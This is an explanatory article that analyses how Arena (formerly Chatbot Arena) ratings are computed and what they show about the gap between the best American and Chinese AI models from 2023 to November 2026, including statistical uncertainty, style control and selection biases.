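# The gap between US and Chinese AI models on Chatbot Arena

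## How Arena ratings are made and what a gap in points means

People who argue that the United States has only a slim lead over China in artificial intelligence often cite a single leaderboard, Arena. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, has used it to put the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one at 2.7%.

Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from AI models without knowing which model wrote which. Researchers at LMSYS, a collaboration between UC Berkeley and four other universities, opened it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later became a separate project called LMArena, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). LMArena then became a company, reported $100 million in seed funding, and shortened its name to Arena. On 22 November Arena (2026) counted 9.2 million votes and 427 models on its main board, which covers text. Each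 model on the board has an Arena score, a number such as 1,464. The top-model gap is the best US model's score minus the best Chinese model's score on the same date.

### From a prompt to a vote

When a visitor to Arena enters a prompt, the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can send follow-up messages to the same pair before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting options as A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. A new pair then answers the next message, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026). Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, but Arena excludes those votes from the rankings, according to its *FAQ*.

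Visitors only have to pick the better of two answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose this simple task because they reasoned that anyone can do it, whereas a large crowd of strangers would not apply one grading scale consistently. They also found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

Arena excludes some votes from its ranking. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes filters that remove surplus copies of very common prompts (around 10% of all votes), conversations in which the user tries to make the models identify themselves (under 4%), and votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Arena also shows new and top-voted models more often so that their scores settle sooner, and its calculation then gives less weight to the kinds of battles that occur often.

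### From votes to scores

Arena calculates ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. A simple count of wins would mislead, because a model that mostly faces strong opponents wins less often than an equally good one that faces weak ones. Bradley–Terry gives each AI model one number for strength, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their numbers. The software uses maximum likelihood estimation, which means it looks for the set of strengths that makes all the recorded votes, taken together, most probable.

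The raw strengths are small numbers around zero. Arena multiplies them by 400 and adds 1,000 so that they look like chess ratings. On that scale, for a difference of d points:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model rated 5 points above its opponent should win 50.7% of the time. With a 39-point lead, it should win 55.6% of the time, getting about 11 more votes than its opponent out of every hundred. With a 300-point lead, it should win about 85% of the time.

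The formula can also compare models that have rarely or never been matched directly. If A takes 60% of the votes against B, and B takes 60% against C, each gap is about 70 points, so A is rated about 141 points above C and should beat it 69% of the time. A comparison between the best American and the best Chinese model can rest largely on such chains of shared opponents. This method assumes that one number can describe a model. If C happened to be good at exactly the prompts on which A is weak, their scores would not show it. Because real preferences need not follow the formula, Chiang and colleagues chose error estimates that remain valid in large samples even when they do not.

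The expected win rate is meant to be the higher-rated model's share of decisive votes, those for A or for B, but ties make it slightly too low. LMSYS said in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post from that December, that it counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, which pulls scores together. If a fifth of the votes between two models are ties, a formula value of 55.6% corresponds to about 57% of the decisive votes.

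In the same post, LMSYS announced that it was moving to Bradley–Terry from Elo, the chess rating system Arena had used since its launch. People still call the scores Elo ratings. Elo updates a rating after every game and gives recent games more weight, which suits players who improve or decline. Most AI models stay fixed once released, so LMSYS preferred a method that ignores the order of votes, and it produced steadier ratings. LMSYS cautioned that companies can change a model running on their own servers without notice.

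### Why a percentage of the score means nothing

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. The votes therefore don't determine where zero lies, and it has to be chosen. Arena calls its own rescaling "purely cosmetic". LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, an analysis of votes from 2025, sets an older model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 1,114 points. The data company Scale AI runs a rival leaderboard on the same statistical principle, and its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) sets Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000.

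A gap expressed as a percentage of a score depends on that choice. If two models score 1,503 and 1,464, the gap of 39 points is 2.7% of the lower score. If every score on the board were lowered by 1,000, the models would score 503 and 464, and the same gap would be 8.4% of the lower score, even though the models and the votes had not changed.

| Difference in points | Expected win rate | As a share of 1,464 | The same gap with every score 1,000 lower |
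|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| 39 | 55.6% | 2.7% | 8.4% |
| 300 | about 85% | 20.5% | 64.7% |

Temperature in Celsius has the same property, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. The mistake matters here because a percentage nearly always makes a gap look small. Even a model that loses 17 votes out of 20 would trail by only about 20%. The percentage also shrinks as scores rise, even if the expected win rate stays the same. A 39-point gap is 3.2% of the 1,217 that OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo scored in December 2023, but 2.6% of the 1,527 that the leader scored in November 2026. The difference in points is a better measure, and the win rate it implies is better still.

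### How certain a difference is

Arena gives each score a margin, such as plus or minus 10 points, because a finite number of votes can only estimate the score. The margin marks a 95% confidence interval. If Arena repeated the voting many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the score that unlimited votes would produce.

A precise rating takes many votes. In the simplest case, with evenly matched opponents whose scores are known exactly and no ties, it takes about 4,600 votes to get a model's margin down to 10 points and about 29,000 to get it down to 4. Halving the margin takes four times the votes. New models therefore start with wide intervals, and comparisons of the latest US and Chinese releases often depend on these models.

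The uncertainty of a difference is larger than that of either score, though smaller than the two margins added together, since both errors will seldom be large and in opposite directions at once. If the errors are independent, the rule is to square the margins, add them and take the square root. With margins of 10 and 4 that gives √(100 + 16), or about 11 points. A measured gap of 39 points would then mean a true gap of somewhere between 28 and 50, and an expected win rate between 54% and 57%. A measured gap of 5 points could be anything from a lead of 16 to a deficit of 6. (Independence is only an approximation, because one calculation produces all the scores from overlapping sets of votes.)

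Arena's own test is more cautious about separating two models. Arena publishes a "rank spread" for each model, from the best to the worst place it could hold given every model's interval, and treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. With margins of 10 and 4, two models stay tied until their scores are at least 14 points apart. A 12-point difference would therefore count as a tie, even though it exceeds the 11-point uncertainty in the difference itself. Models that are "statistically tied" on Arena may still differ in strength.

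The interval around a rating accounts only for chance in who voted on what. If voters reward something other than the quality of an answer, more votes will narrow the interval but won't correct the rating.

### Style control

Length and layout are the best-known example. In August 2024 many users were puzzled that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users expected from experience. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* attributed these rankings partly to presentation and introduced a correction called style control.

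For every vote, the correction adds four quantities to the Bradley–Terry calculation: the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. It divides each difference by the two answers' combined total, so answers of 520 and 500 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) count as almost equal, at 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens count as very different, at 0.33. The software then estimates each model's strength together with voters' preference for longer or more heavily formatted answers, and excludes the estimated effect of that preference from the models' scores.

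Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. The ranking changed considerably, with GPT-4o-mini falling from 6th to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Shifts of that size among leading models are enough to change a small gap between the US and China.

The correction has weak points, which LMSYS acknowledged. It is a statistical adjustment to votes already cast, not the result of an experiment. An answer may be longer because it shows its reasoning, so removing the effect of length can also remove some real quality. The original four features also leave out other ways an answer can charm voters. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena later tried adding emoji and emotional tone.

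Style control began as an optional view and is now the default for text. The changelog, which begins in July 2025, doesn't date the switch, but it must have happened by 26 August 2025, when Arena announced that its separate web search leaderboard would return to ordinary Bradley–Terry scores as an exception. Arena still releases text scores with and without style control. If a gap from early 2024 is compared with one from 2026 and the two come from different versions, part of the change may be due to the method.

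### Old scores move

Arena recalculates every model's score with each update, so a model can gain or lose points because voters' tastes have shifted, because its former opponents have been re-rated, or because the company has changed its procedure. The site's 2025 redesign let people continue a conversation after voting, with the winning answer passed on to the next pair, and about 30% of votes came from these later rounds. LMArena found that including these votes lowered the scores of all Google's Gemini models and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

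Arena made a larger change on 12 May 2026, when it began counting votes from battles that had started as direct chats, in which a user talks to one model of their choice. It had been turning 10% of direct chats into battles between two randomly drawn models since March, and over the month after the change it added the earlier votes too, warning that existing scores might shift slightly. Voters in these battles favoured Model A, the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena adjusts for both biases as it does for length, by adding a term for each to the calculation. It also discards battles in which the user skips the vote, so every vote it counts from them picks a winner. Because ties pull scores together, their absence alone may widen gaps a little.

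The converted chats lean towards longer queries, harder prompts and coding, so the change also altered what the board measures. Even before the change, the prompts went beyond small talk. In the 2025 data, LMArena classed 37% of prompts as hard, 26% as coding and 7% as mathematics, with some prompts in more than one category. Still, Arena heads the text board "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", and it ranks models on web development and on longer tasks with tools separately. A 39-point lead on the text board means that people more often prefer one model's answers to the things they happen to ask.

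## The gap on the leaderboard from 2023 to November 2026

The AI Index calculates figures such as 2.7% by taking the difference between the scores of the top US and Chinese models on a given date and dividing it by the lower score. The calculation uses only those two models, so one company's release can change the gap between the countries.

*Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (AI Index, 2025) shows the top American model's lead over the top Chinese model shrinking from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025, when their scores were 1,385 and 1,362. If the top American model scored 1,217 in January 2024, as GPT-4-Turbo had in December 2023, its lead was about 103 points. On that assumption, the American model's expected win rate against the Chinese model fell from about 64% to 53% in thirteen months.

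Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* continues the comparison to March 2026, when the top American model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, with 1,464. HAI wrote that the gap had "effectively closed". That fairly describes the change since 2023, but the 39-point gap was larger than the 23 points in the previous year's edition.

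### The climb to DeepSeek-R1

HAI's series begins in May 2023, when the best Chinese model on Arena was ChatGLM-6B, a small model from Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu (now Z.ai). At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 led Vicuna-13B, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), by 174 points. ChatGLM-6B was also open-weight, so it trailed GPT-4 by at least that much, which means GPT-4 should have won at least 73% of decisive votes against it.

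HAI's chart marks five later Chinese leaders: Qwen-14B-Chat, GLM-4-0520, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview. They came from four companies (Alibaba made both Qwen models), so the best Chinese model has rarely come from the same developer for long.

Arena still ranks most of the older models and rates them all in one calculation, so its leaderboard of 22 November 2026 shows how each Chinese model compares with a leading American model from the same period.

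| Chinese model | Developer | Released | Place in Nov 2026 | American model of the period | Place in Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | Zhipu and Tsinghua | March 2023 | 423 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 307 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat | Alibaba | September 2023 | 395 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 307 |
| GLM-4-0520 | Zhipu | May 2024 | 320 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 236 |
| Yi-Lightning | 01.AI | October 2024 | 258 | o1-preview | 188 |
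| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 219 | o1 | 168 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 175 | o1 | 168 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | Alibaba | January 2025 | 205 | o1 | 168 |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | Alibaba | July 2025 | 136 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 |

Ranks are only a rough measure of the gap, because the number of points between them varies and many entries are versions of the same model. Still, the order is consistent with a fast climb by Chinese models. Yi-Lightning ranks just above the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo (264th) and just below the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (251st). It had therefore roughly caught up with OpenAI's ordinary chat models, but it was well behind o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering.

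DeepSeek-V3 did better when it was new. It was seventh in the AI Index's list of Arena's top ten for January 2025, and another Chinese model, StepFun's Step-2-16K-Exp, was ninth. The other eight were American. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length like o1, came out on 20 January and nearly closed the remaining gap with o1.

### Two gaps for February 2025

The 2025 edition gives an American lead of 23 points for February 2025, and the 2026 edition gives 5 points for the same month. In the 2025 edition, a Google model leads with 1,385 points, ahead of OpenAI's best at 1,366 and DeepSeek's at 1,362. In the 2026 edition, OpenAI's o1 leads with 1,405, and DeepSeek-R1 has 1,400.

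DeepSeek's score is 38 points higher in the later edition and OpenAI's best is 39 points higher, so the gap between them only grew from 4 points to 5. The US-China gap shrank because Google's best model lost its lead over both. If o1 led the later edition with 1,405, Google's best model scored no higher, so it gained at most 20 points.

Style control, Arena's correction for length and formatting, is the most likely reason. HAI notes that its 2026 series uses the correction. The 2025 chart has no such note and dates from a time when the correction may still have been optional. If Google's model won some of its votes because its answers were long or heavily formatted, the correction would have lowered its score relative to those of o1 and R1.

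Later recalculation may have contributed. HAI's corrected series starts in May 2023, before style control existed, so at least the early scores must have been calculated later. Arena also strengthened its filter for repeated prompts and changed its weighting of battles in July 2025, then revised its data filters again in January 2026. It is unclear whether these changes affected the February 2025 scores. The two editions may also have used different days of the month.

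The 5-point figure is better to compare with later gaps because HAI's March 2026 scores and Arena's current text board both use style control. With style control, the gap widened in the year before HAI wrote that it had closed. The American lead grew from 5 points to 39 in thirteen months, and the expected win rate rose from 50.7% to 55.6%.

### Trailed, matched or surpassed

HAI describes February 2025 in three ways. In one passage DeepSeek-R1 "trailed" o1 by 5 points, in another it "briefly matched" the top American model, and in a third DeepSeek had "briefly matched and surpassed" the top American systems. The scores support the first description, and the second is reasonable because 5 points is well within the usual uncertainty for new models. Neither edition has a score that supports the third. The confusion may come from Arena's rule for ties, which can rank a model joint first even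 if its score is slightly lower.

HAI also wrote that American and Chinese models had "traded places at the top of performance rankings multiple times" since early 2025, but its published Arena figures don't show this. The American model is ahead every time HAI gives Arena scores for the top model from each country. HAI describes the gap over the past year as moving between "near parity and low single digits", in percent, which means the American lead varied in size but never reversed. The statement about trading places may be true of other rankings, or of brief periods between the dates HAI gives.

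HAI also reported that four companies were within 25 points of each other in March 2026. These were Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, which spanned 22 points. The finding is easy to misquote as covering six companies, because HAI then listed six in the top tier with their scores, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Alibaba was 54 points behind Anthropic, and DeepSeek was 79 behind, enough for Anthropic's model to win about 61% of decisive votes against DeepSeek's.

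The list of six also omits the two strongest Chinese developers of that month. ByteDance had 1,464 points and Zhipu's GLM-5 had 1,454, while Alibaba, the highest-scoring Chinese developer on the list, had 1,449. Calculating the gap between the US and China from that list would therefore give 54 points instead of 39.

### July to November 2026

Weekly summaries of Arena's text board show the gap after March. Most of the figures below come from *AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026), a weekly ranking published by a Chinese technology news site. The October figures come from *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (杨, 2026), and the March figures come from HAI.

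| Date or end of week, 2026 | Top US model | Top Chinese model | Gap in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, 1,464 | 39 | 55.6% |
| 12 July | Claude Fable 5, 1,505 | Qwen3.7-Max-Preview, 1,475 (17th) | 30 | 54.3% |
| 2 August | Claude Fable 5, 1,509 | Qwen3.8-Max, 1,496 (5th) | 13 | 51.9% |
| 6 September | Claude Fable 5, 1,507 | Kimi K3, 1,489 (12th) | 18 | 52.6% |
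| 18 October | Gemini 4 Argon, 1,525 | Kimi K3, 1,488 (16th) | 37 | 55.3% |
| 22 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | Kimi K3, 1,488 (22nd) | 39 | 55.6% |

An American model leads in every row. IT之家 tends to treat leading models less than 30 points apart as tied within the margin of error, but that threshold is too wide when the models have many votes. In September both leaders had margins of plus or minus 5, so the uncertainty in their difference was about 7 points, and an 18-point lead was clearly more than chance.

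Two Chinese releases narrowed the gap that summer. The first was Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released on 16 July. In June, Moonshot's best model had ranked 31st with 1,462 points (Arena, 2026). IT之家 reported that K3 entered the top ten of the text board in its first week and took first place on a separate board for front-end coding (building web pages).

Moonshot's K3 caught up with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the text board but remained behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In the list for 12 July, Sol was eighth with 1,486 points, 19 behind Fable 5. By 2 August, K3 had 1,485 points and was 24 behind Fable 5. Axios reported that K3 had tied with Sol in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Its story the next day was titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), a claim the text board did not support.

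### The early score behind the August gap

The second release, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, produced the smallest gap in the table, at 13 points. Arena added it to the text board on 2 August, and IT之家 listed it in fifth place that week with 1,496 points, plus or minus 10, from 3,327 votes. Fable 5's score had a margin of error of 6 points, so the gap had an uncertainty of about 12 points, and Fable 5's true lead could have been from 1 to 25 points.

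Five weeks later, IT之家 reported Qwen3.8-Max in 22nd place with a score of 1,480 from 13,346 votes, down 16 points and 17 places. That score still included the first 3,327 votes, so the votes cast after 2 August must have averaged below 1,480. If the score is treated as an average weighted by the number of votes, the later votes alone come to about 1,475.

Some of this fall is to be expected when one picks the top model on a list. When several models are about equally good, the one with the luckiest early votes tends to come first, and luck matters most for a model with few votes. Its score usually drifts back down as votes accumulate. The voters and their prompts can also change after a launch. Arena labels a score "preliminary" when the developer tested the model anonymously before release and Arena has not yet collected enough votes since the release.

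The early score exaggerated Alibaba's position, but the gap had narrowed. By 22 November, after far more voting, IT之家 reported scores of 1,504 for Fable 5, 1,488 for Kimi K3 and 1,484 for Qwen3.8-Max. Among the models available in early August, the best American one, Fable 5, was therefore 16 points ahead of the best Chinese one, Kimi K3. The earlier 13-point gap was close to this estimate, although it was based on the wrong Chinese model.

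### Why the gap widened again

The gap doubled between September and November because Google released stronger models, while Kimi K3's score hardly changed. Gemini 4 Argon joined the text leaderboard on 30 September and had 1,525 points by 18 October, 18 more than September's top model, Fable 5, had scored. The next American model in October, Claude Opus 5.5, had 1,507. Without Google, the American lead that month would have been 19 points, almost the same as in September.

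The same was true to a lesser extent in November. Meta's Muse Wonder, the best American model outside Google, scored 1,512 on Arena's own board, 24 points more than Kimi K3. OpenAI had no model in the top 15, so its best model on that board scored at most 1,493, which is 5 points above K3. The 39-point gap is Google's lead over Moonshot, and it overstates how far a typical leading American company was ahead of a Chinese one.

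Gemini 4 Carbon's score should be read with the same caution as Qwen3.8-Max's. It entered the list for the week to 15 November with 1,526 points, according to IT之家, and a week later it had 1,527, plus or minus 10, from only 4,262 votes. Argon's score is more reliable for comparison because it is based on 27,193 votes. Argon had 1,520 points, which put it 32 points, plus or minus about 6, ahead of Kimi K3. IT之家 still had Carbon at 1,527 and K3 at 1,488 in the list for the week to 29 November.

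K3 fell from 12th place in early September to 22nd in late November, though its score dropped by only one point. It lost places because American companies kept adding models above it and because Arena ranks different settings of the same model separately. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, appears in both 7th and 13th place. Moonshot's successor to K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, entered the text board slightly below K3.

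The gap was 39 points in both March and November, although both countries had new leaders by November. The top American and Chinese scores each rose by 24 points over those eight months. Opus 4.6, the American leader in March, still had 1,503 points in November, which suggests that the scale had not moved much near the top. Kimi K3, the Chinese leader in November, was still 15 points below Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty of about 5 points.

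## Whether the leaderboard treats US and Chinese models alike

Arena's basic procedure favours neither country. Because the voting is blind, visitors can't easily reward or punish a model for being Chinese. Arena calculates every model's score the same way, and the leading models have thousands of votes. Visitors also write their own prompts, so developers have no fixed answer key to train on. Some prompts do recur, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that only 7.3% of the prompts Arena sent to one company's models in December 2024 came back word for word in January 2025.

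Unequal treatment can still come from which models developers enter, how often Arena shows them, who votes and what they ask.

### Private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the main study of unequal access. Most of its authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. The researchers combined records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Those records omit private variants, the unreleased versions of a model that a developer tests on Arena before choosing what to publish. To find these variants, the researchers ran a script that entered about 150 battles a day from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them.

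| Developer | Private variants found on the main board | Highest share of one day's battles for a single model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 17.9% |
| Google | 10 | 34.2% |
| Amazon | 7 | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 34.0% |
| xAI | 1 | 22.0% |
| Anthropic | 0 | 16.2% |
| Alibaba | 1 | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 13.2% |
| Tencent | 0 | 10.4% |
| Zhipu | 0 | 7.4% |
| StepFun | 1 | 5.7% |

The script identified two Chinese variants, against 44 from Meta, Google and Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the separate board for images, for a total of 43. These counts are rough because 14 more models could not be traced to a maker and the period included Meta's preparations for its Llama 4 release. The daily shares come from samples of 100 to 204 battles, so they could be off by several percentage points. Even so, Google and OpenAI each had a model that appeared about twice as often as any Chinese model did on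 its busiest day.

In its reply, Arena denied favouring large companies. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies tested more because they built more. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. The "preliminary" label on today's board serves the same purpose.

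Even when the rules are the same for everyone, the practice widens the measured gap if American companies test many more variants than Chinese ones. The audit covers early 2025, so it can't show who tested variants of the models that led in 2026.

### How much choosing the best score helps

Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants, and Arena measures each with a standard error of 10 points (a margin of about 20). On average, the highest of the ten scores will be 1.54 standard errors, or about 15 points, above the variant's true score. That is more than the 13-point gap of early August 2026 and over a third of November's 39-point gap.

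The standard error of a model's score is 10 points after about 1,200 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000. With 3,000 votes each, the best of ten variants scores about 10 points too high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that picking the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each adds 18 points, but it uses an approximation that runs high. The exact figure under the same assumptions is about 14, and Arena's own estimate is 11.

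Arena also pointed out that this advantage fades as new votes arrive, because they are cast after the developer has chosen which variant to release. If 3,000 early votes put a model 14 points too high, another 24,000 votes would cut the error to less than 2 points. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had enough votes to remove most of any such advantage from its score. Gemini 4 Carbon had far fewer, so its score could still be too high if Google chose it from many variants.

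The advantage lasts longer if the variants' true scores differ. Suppose those scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the measurement error is again 10. The top scorer of ten would then appear about 34 points above the average variant. Roughly 7 of those points would be luck, and the other 27 would remain however many new votes were added. Arena considers this a benefit, since testing helps developers find their best model. But the test identifies the variant that Arena's voters like best, which may not be the best for other work.

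Cohere tried both cases on the live site. Two identical copies of its Aya Vision 8B model scored 1,052 and 1,069. Arena noted that this difference was well within the margin of error. Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097. That 38-point difference is almost as large as the gap between US and Chinese models, but it barely exceeds the uncertainty of about 34 points. The researchers also simulated 20 different versions and found a gain of about 50 points. Arena objected that the gain in such a simulation depends on how much variation its designers assume.

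Comparing countries by their single best models creates a similar bias, even without private testing. Imagine ten American and three Chinese models that are all equally good, each with a 10-point margin of error. On average, the top American score would be about 8 points too high and the top Chinese score about 4, so the American models would appear to lead by 3 or 4 points. American companies have more entries. In early 2025, the script found 15 public models from Google alone and 14 from all Chinese developers across the text and image boards. This bias widens the gap, but it is too small to explain a lead like Argon's 32 points over Kimi K3.

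### Access to prompts and votes

Developers whose models appear more often also get more data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, and that these two, Meta and Anthropic had together received 62.8%. A company that hosts its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to the model. If another firm hosts the model, as can happen with open-weight models, the developer may have to rely on public data or ask Arena for a 20% sample of the model's battles. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so their developers may be at a disadvantage.

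To find out whether Arena data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, were slightly lower with Arena data, at 64.4% and 65.9% compared with 66.5% without it. The Arena data made the model better at Arena's kind of prompt but not better in general.

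Arena objected that an AI model rather than human voters had judged these answers, and that a fixed set of 500 prompts does not represent the live site. The size of the effect on a leading model is also unknown. A company with a popular chatbot already has plenty of conversations to learn from, so Arena's data may add little. Developers in either country can also use the data that Arena publishes, including 140,000 conversations that LMArena (2025) released. Unequal access probably widens the gap, but nobody has measured by how much.

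### Who votes and what they ask

Arena's voters are volunteers, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes them as leaning towards software developers. According to LMArena, their prompts in mid-2025 came in more than 100 languages, with slightly more than half in English. The share of prompts in Chinese fell from 16.4% in March 2024 to 6.2% in January 2025. If Chinese models do relatively better in Chinese, the small share of Chinese prompts makes the American lead larger than it would be among users in China.

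Results from a Chinese copy of Arena suggest that rankings depend heavily on who votes. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a site with the same blind voting and nearly the same statistics, promoted on the Chinese apps WeChat and Douyin. In March 2025, six of the site's top seven text models were Chinese. Yi-Lightning scored 38 points more than OpenAI's o1-preview, although o1-preview ranks well above Yi-Lightning on Arena. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models did not make the top ten, and the paper notes that these models also did less well in Arena's own Chinese category.

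On the Chinese site, OpenAI's o1-mini still led the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Doubao-pro, by 1,149 points to 1,135. The 14-point lead was within the margin of error, but it shows that a country can fill most of the top places and still trail when only each country's best model is compared. The site also differed from Chatbot Arena in more than language. It mainly included models from Chinese companies, and about 68% of the prompts in a sample sought information and 8% involved programming.

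Language probably has a modest effect on Arena's overall score. If a Chinese model did 40 points better against its American rival in Chinese than in other languages, raising the Chinese share of prompts from 6% to 20% would narrow the gap by about 6 points.

Arena's categories could give a more direct answer, but small ones are too noisy to use. On 21 December 2025, Arena ranked a Baidu model first in one category of its text board with 1,503 points and a Google model second with 1,502. Baidu's score came from 179 votes and Google's from 425, so the 1-point Chinese lead had an uncertainty of about 56 points. Arena has released the full history of its boards, so anyone can calculate the gap over time in the larger categories.

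Easy prompts probably make the gap look smaller, because when two models both answer a question well, voters choose mostly by taste. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) found that Meta's small Llama-3-8B-Instruct performed about as well as an early GPT-4 on English prompts overall, but fell well behind on those that required specialist knowledge or problem-solving. If American models are stronger on difficult work, as HKU Business School's *Evaluation of Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities in Chinese-Language Contexts* found for models released up to September 2025, a leaderboard with many easy prompts understates their lead.

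Voters may also miss errors in answers to hard questions, especially when they asked because they didn't know the answer. Chiang and colleagues found agreement between the crowd and experts, but they studied much weaker models, whose mistakes were probably easier to spot. If voters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, their votes split more evenly and the scores move closer together. The scores would then understate a real lead in accuracy, whichever country held it.

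Changes to the conversation format can affect both US and Chinese models. LMArena found that the votes from later rounds that lowered the Gemini models' scores also noticeably lowered the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, so the effect on the national gap may have been small.

### Answer style and tuning for votes

The evidence from 2024 and 2025 suggests that formatting helped the leading American models more than the leading Chinese ones. Style control, which corrects for formatting, is the most likely reason the AI Index's later edition gives a smaller American lead for February 2025. On the Chinese site, Zheng and colleagues found that style control moved o1-mini from joint first to joint third and left two Chinese models, GLM-4-Plus and Hunyuan-Turbo, joint first. In LMSYS's original test of style control on hard prompts, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 rose from 16th to 14th.

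These shifts reflect the habits of particular models more than any national style. Two other Chinese models, Nanbeige2-Turbo and Yi-Lightning, lost ground on the Chinese site after the correction. Users there also preferred formatting more strongly than Arena's users did. The coefficient for bold text was 0.170, compared with roughly zero in Arena's data, and the coefficient for headings was 0.156, compared with 0.043. Chinese developers who format answers to please users at home might therefore gain less on Arena. The default text board already uses style control, so the remaining concern is appeal that it doesn't capture, such as a warm or flattering tone.

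The best-known case of tuning a model for Arena votes is Meta's, from April 2025. Its entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a customised model that Meta had optimised for human preference. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena said it was updating its policies. An Arena score may therefore belong to a different model from the one people can download. This case doesn't show which country's developers tune for Arena more, so tuning could be widening or narrowing the gap.

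Chinese models might lose some votes by refusing political questions. A model that won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown will probably lose to one that does. LMSYS suggested in 2024 that style control could also adjust for words associated with refusal, but the original correction didn't include them, so any effect of refusals stayed in the scores. The effect is probably small. If a Chinese model refused 1% of prompts and lost all of those battles instead of half, its score would fall by about 3.5 points. American models also refuse some requests, which would offset part of the difference.

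### Missing and late models

Arena publishes scores only for models that are available to the public. The gap therefore covers only released models, and it understates the American lead if American companies are holding back stronger models than Chinese companies are.

Some released models may also be missing from the text board. Arena's changelog records that Seed 2.1 Pro Preview, from ByteDance, the Chinese leader in March, joined the coding board on 21 June, but it lists no text entry for the model up to 26 October. The same is true of StepFun's Step 5 Preview and, among American models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. But the changelog is incomplete, since it also has no text entry for Kimi K3, which was on the text board. Missing models would make November's gap too wide only if a Chinese one were better than the Chinese leader, Kimi K3, and too narrow only if an American one were better than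 the American leader, Gemini 4 Carbon.

Delays in adding a model to the text board can change the gap on a particular date but have little effect on a trend over several months. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash joined the text board on 25 September, 15 days after it joined the coding board. The delay was six days for GPT-6 Astra, and Gemini 4 Argon joined both boards on the same day.

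## What other measures say about the gap

Arena also runs leaderboards for other kinds of work, and on 22 November 2026 the American lead was larger on those than on the text board. IT之家 listed the leaders on the web development (WebDev) board and the agent board, which covers tasks that models do with tools.

| Board | What Arena compares | Top US model | Top Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
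| Text | Votes on chat answers | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | Kimi K3, 1,488 | 39 points |
| WebDev | Votes on web pages and apps | Claude Fable 5.2, 1,824 | Qwen4-Max, 1,751 | 73 points |
| Agent | Outcomes of working sessions | Claude Fable 5.2, +27.4% | Qwen4-Max, +7.3% | 20.1 percentage points |

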